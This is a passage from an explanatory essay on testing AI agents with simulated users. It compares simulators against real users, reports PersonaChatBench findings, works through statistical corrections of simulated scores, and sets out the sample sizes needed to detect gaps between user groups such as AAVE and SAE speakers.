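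That perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers designed both the faults and the checks. A fault also counted as detected if any one measure fell reliably, which is easier than picking out bad conversations. At a threshold that let through 5% of conversations with faults in goal, requirements or manner, the best measure kept only 10% of the sound simulated conversations. When half of the simulated users approved broken work, none of the measures of behaviour across sessions detected this. Cutting sessions short even raised some scores, because the ordinary simulated users talked for longer than real people do.

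It can also be hard to say what counts as a fault. One real user asked the agent for ideas for a new YouTube channel and chose alternate history from its suggestions. In the replay, the simulated user chose internet mysteries. VISTA and SWE-Together gave this full marks on goals, while the new check marked it as a major change of goal. But a real person who heard different suggestions might well have chosen something else.

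### Six simulators on 351 sessions

The researchers then applied their checks to six simulators, using 351 sessions by 348 people in 23 languages. Each score is out of 100:

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Behaviour across users | Match with each user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with a user profile | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena's method (GPT-5 mini) | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a user profile | 42 | 73 | 84 |
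| Luna with a user profile | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench's method (GPT-4.1) | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to play users | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator was best at every level. For ranking, the published correlations imply that SimulatorArena's method put about 30 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents in the same order as real users did, compared with 26 for Claude Sonnet 5. That difference is too small to show which is better. The purpose-built simulator did worst on two of the three levels, another disappointing result in an outside test, although it saw only the agent's text and not the files the agent produced.

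The main results pool all 23 languages, which average only 15 sessions each. These pooled results can't show whether a simulator that does well overall also does well for speakers of a given language, such as Azerbaijani.

The real ranking of agents itself measures satisfaction. A language model labelled real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent, counting acceptance in the agent's favour and corrections or rejections against it. Ending a session also counted in its favour, though some people leave because they have given up. If real users accept broken work because they can't see that it's broken, a simulated user who does the same helps reproduce the ranking. The researchers all have ties to Arena, which runs a preference leaderboard, so they have an interest in treating users' reactions as the standard. Their method would work equally well with a ranking based on measured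 outcomes.

A check on outcomes should also cover the failures, because a simulator can match the human success rate while the failures occur in different conversations from those with human users. A developer who studied the simulated failures would then fix the wrong problems. *CUEing User Simulators* compares simulated and human conversations on whether the user, the agent or the environment caused each failure, and on what kind of mistake the agent made.

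### When the varied users are all simulated

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 recent models on 806 tasks in health, coding, maths, finance, customer service and travel. Several simulated users brought the same task, each with a private card describing their knowledge, priorities and way of communicating. The researchers scored separately whether the assistant completed the task and whether it met the needs the user had expressed.

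Averaged over the models, the gap between the easiest and hardest type of user ranged from 1.6 points in maths to 9.0 in customer service. The gap could be larger for individual models. GPT-6 Astra completed 94.7% of customer-service tasks for users who doubted themselves and 72.0% of the same tasks for users who asked for reasons. Requests for reasons sometimes led assistants to transfer customers to a manager unnecessarily. In health, informed users volunteered more of their medical history, and all 20 models covered more of the necessary questions with them than with private, hurried users.

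The assistant often completed the task without fully meeting the user's needs. In 43.8% of the coding conversations that produced a working program and had a score for needs, the assistant fell short on at least one need, such as an accurate explanation. In customer service, self-doubting users had the highest average task score and the lowest score for needs. They wanted the assistant to check a fact against their records, but it could complete the task without checking.

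These results show that an assistant's performance depends on how the user behaves. They can also reveal weaknesses worth fixing however common they are, such as an agent calling a manager whenever someone asks "why?" But the results can't show how many real customers ask for reasons, or whether self-doubting people behave as the card describes. A model audited the simulated users and passed 95.7% of the conversations in five of the six fields, but it checked whether they followed their cards and the facts of the task, so a simulated user that followed a stereotype could still pass. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their personas aren't a representative sample and that the audit doesn't establish that the simulated users behave like people.

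A benchmark of this kind can suggest which differences between users to look for, but a developer needs data from real people to find out which users are served badly.

### Correcting a simulated score

People don't have to repeat every simulated conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set of tasks. The human results can also correct the simulated ones. For any task, the human result equals the simulated result plus the difference between them, and averages add up in the same way:

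average human result = average simulated result + average of (human − simulated)

The first average on the right is easy to estimate from a large simulation. Estimating the second requires human data, but only for a sample of tasks that both people and simulated users have done. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference, and *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) cites several recent studies of similar corrections for simulated surveys.

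Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of all simulated conversations. On the paired tasks, it succeeds 45% of the time with people and 65% with simulated users. The corrected estimate is 70 + (45 − 65) = 50%. Using the human sample alone would have given 45%, but its tasks were slightly harder than average, as the drop in simulated success from 70% to 65% shows.

The paired tasks must be a random sample of all the tasks. If a developer instead picks equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the results for each difficulty level must be weighted by that level's share of the full test. The people must also resemble the users whose success rate the developer wants to estimate.

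The correction removes the simulator's average error, but it doesn't always save work. With *N* simulated conversations and *n* paired tasks, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is about

Var(*S*)/*N* + Var(*H* − *S*)/*n*

where *S* and *H* are 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The first term almost disappears when the simulation is large. People alone would give a variance of Var(*H*)/*n*, so the simulation saves work only if *H* − *S* varies less than *H* does. That depends on whether people and simulated users succeed on the same tasks. In the example, Var(*H*) is 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25:

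| Paired tasks with the same result | Var(*H* − *S*) | Human conversations needed, compared with using people alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% (the most possible here) | 0.16 | 35% fewer |
| 71% | 0.25 | about the same |
| 60% | 0.36 | 45% more |

A simulator that agrees with people on seven tasks in ten is therefore no help when used this way. The developer can do better by using only part of the simulated adjustment:

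human average + *w* × (simulated average on all tasks − simulated average on paired tasks)

A weight *w* of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 leaves the simulation out. In the middle row of the table, the best weight is about a half. The estimate becomes 45 + 0.5 × 5 = 47.5%, and the developer needs about 22% fewer human conversations than without the simulation. If simulated and human results are unrelated, the best weight is zero and the simulation doesn't reduce the number of human conversations needed. Averaging many runs of each simulated task also helps, because it removes some chance variation at little cost.

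### Why each group needs its own sample

A correction learned from one group can be badly wrong for another. In the τ-bench experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent's success rate was 50% with simulated users, 50.6% with real speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% with real speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated rate therefore needs a correction of +0.6 points for SAE speakers and −10.6 points for AAVE speakers. If one person in 20 in the human sample spoke AAVE and the rest spoke SAE, the pooled correction would be 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 10.6, or about zero. A developer who applied it would still overestimate the agent's success with AAVE speakers by more than 10 points.

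Simulation can't replace people when the question is whether two groups differ. If both groups do the same tasks and the developer compares them with the same simulated customer, the simulated results cancel out:

(simulated + *H*₁ − simulated) − (simulated + *H*₂ − simulated) = *H*₁ − *H*₂

Only the human results are left. A simulator could help here only if it reproduced the difference between the groups, and none has yet been shown to do that.

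How many people does it take? For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of conversations in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With success rates of 50.6% and 39.4%, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.489 / 0.0125, or about 305 conversations per group. At the pace Seshadri and colleagues allowed, that is roughly 45 to 50 hours of participants' time per group. Detecting a gap of five points would take about 1,500 conversations per group, because halving the gap quadruples the required sample.

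These figures assume that the conversations are independent, and they aren't if each person does several. Someone who types unclearly will probably do so every time. The sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of conversations per person and *r* is the correlation between results from the same person. With four conversations each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.3, so each group needs about 400 conversations from 100 people. With a correlation of 0.2, it needs about 490 from 122 people. Seshadri and colleagues had about 100 AAVE speakers, close to the smaller of these numbers.

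### One test for preference, satisfaction and outcome

One experiment could check both simulated users and stated preferences. Suppose a company is choosing between two agents, A and B. It recruits SAE speakers, AAVE speakers and non-native speakers at several measured levels of English, with enough people in each group. Participants bring a problem of their own where possible. Otherwise, they get instructions in the language they read best.

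Each participant first writes down what they want, including whether they want the job done for them or want to learn how to do it. They then see how each agent would begin and pick the one they expect to help more. The software assigns them one of the agents at random, regardless of this preference. They rate their satisfaction right after the conversation.

The researchers then measure the outcome of each task. For a refund, they compare what the person asked for with what the agent did in the database. Someone who wanted to learn gets a similar problem a week later, to solve without the agent. Participants then learn their result, rate the agent again and choose which agent they would use next time. Simulated users do the same tasks with both agents, and the researchers compare their choices, ratings and success rates with those of each group.

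Here are some invented results for two of the groups:

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred agent A beforehand | 60% | 60% |
| Satisfied with A / with B | 80% / 78% | 78% / 76% |
| Succeeded with A / with B | 70% / 72% | 48% / 66% |

Users prefer agent A and are more satisfied with it, by the same margin in each group. Only the outcomes show that non-native speakers do much worse with it. Perhaps A guesses in cases where B would ask a question, and non-native speakers don't notice when the guess is wrong. If they made up a tenth of the sample, the overall success rate would be 67.8% for A and 71.4% for B, and few companies would investigate a gap of that size.

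The company would need about 115 independent conversations per agent to detect the 18-point gap among non-native speakers, and about 270 per agent in each group to show that the choice of agent matters more for them than for native speakers. It should also set aside some of the human conversations for testing before looking at them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing a simulator on different conversations from those used to improve it, because a simulator adjusted to fit one set of people will look more accurate on them than it is on anyone else.
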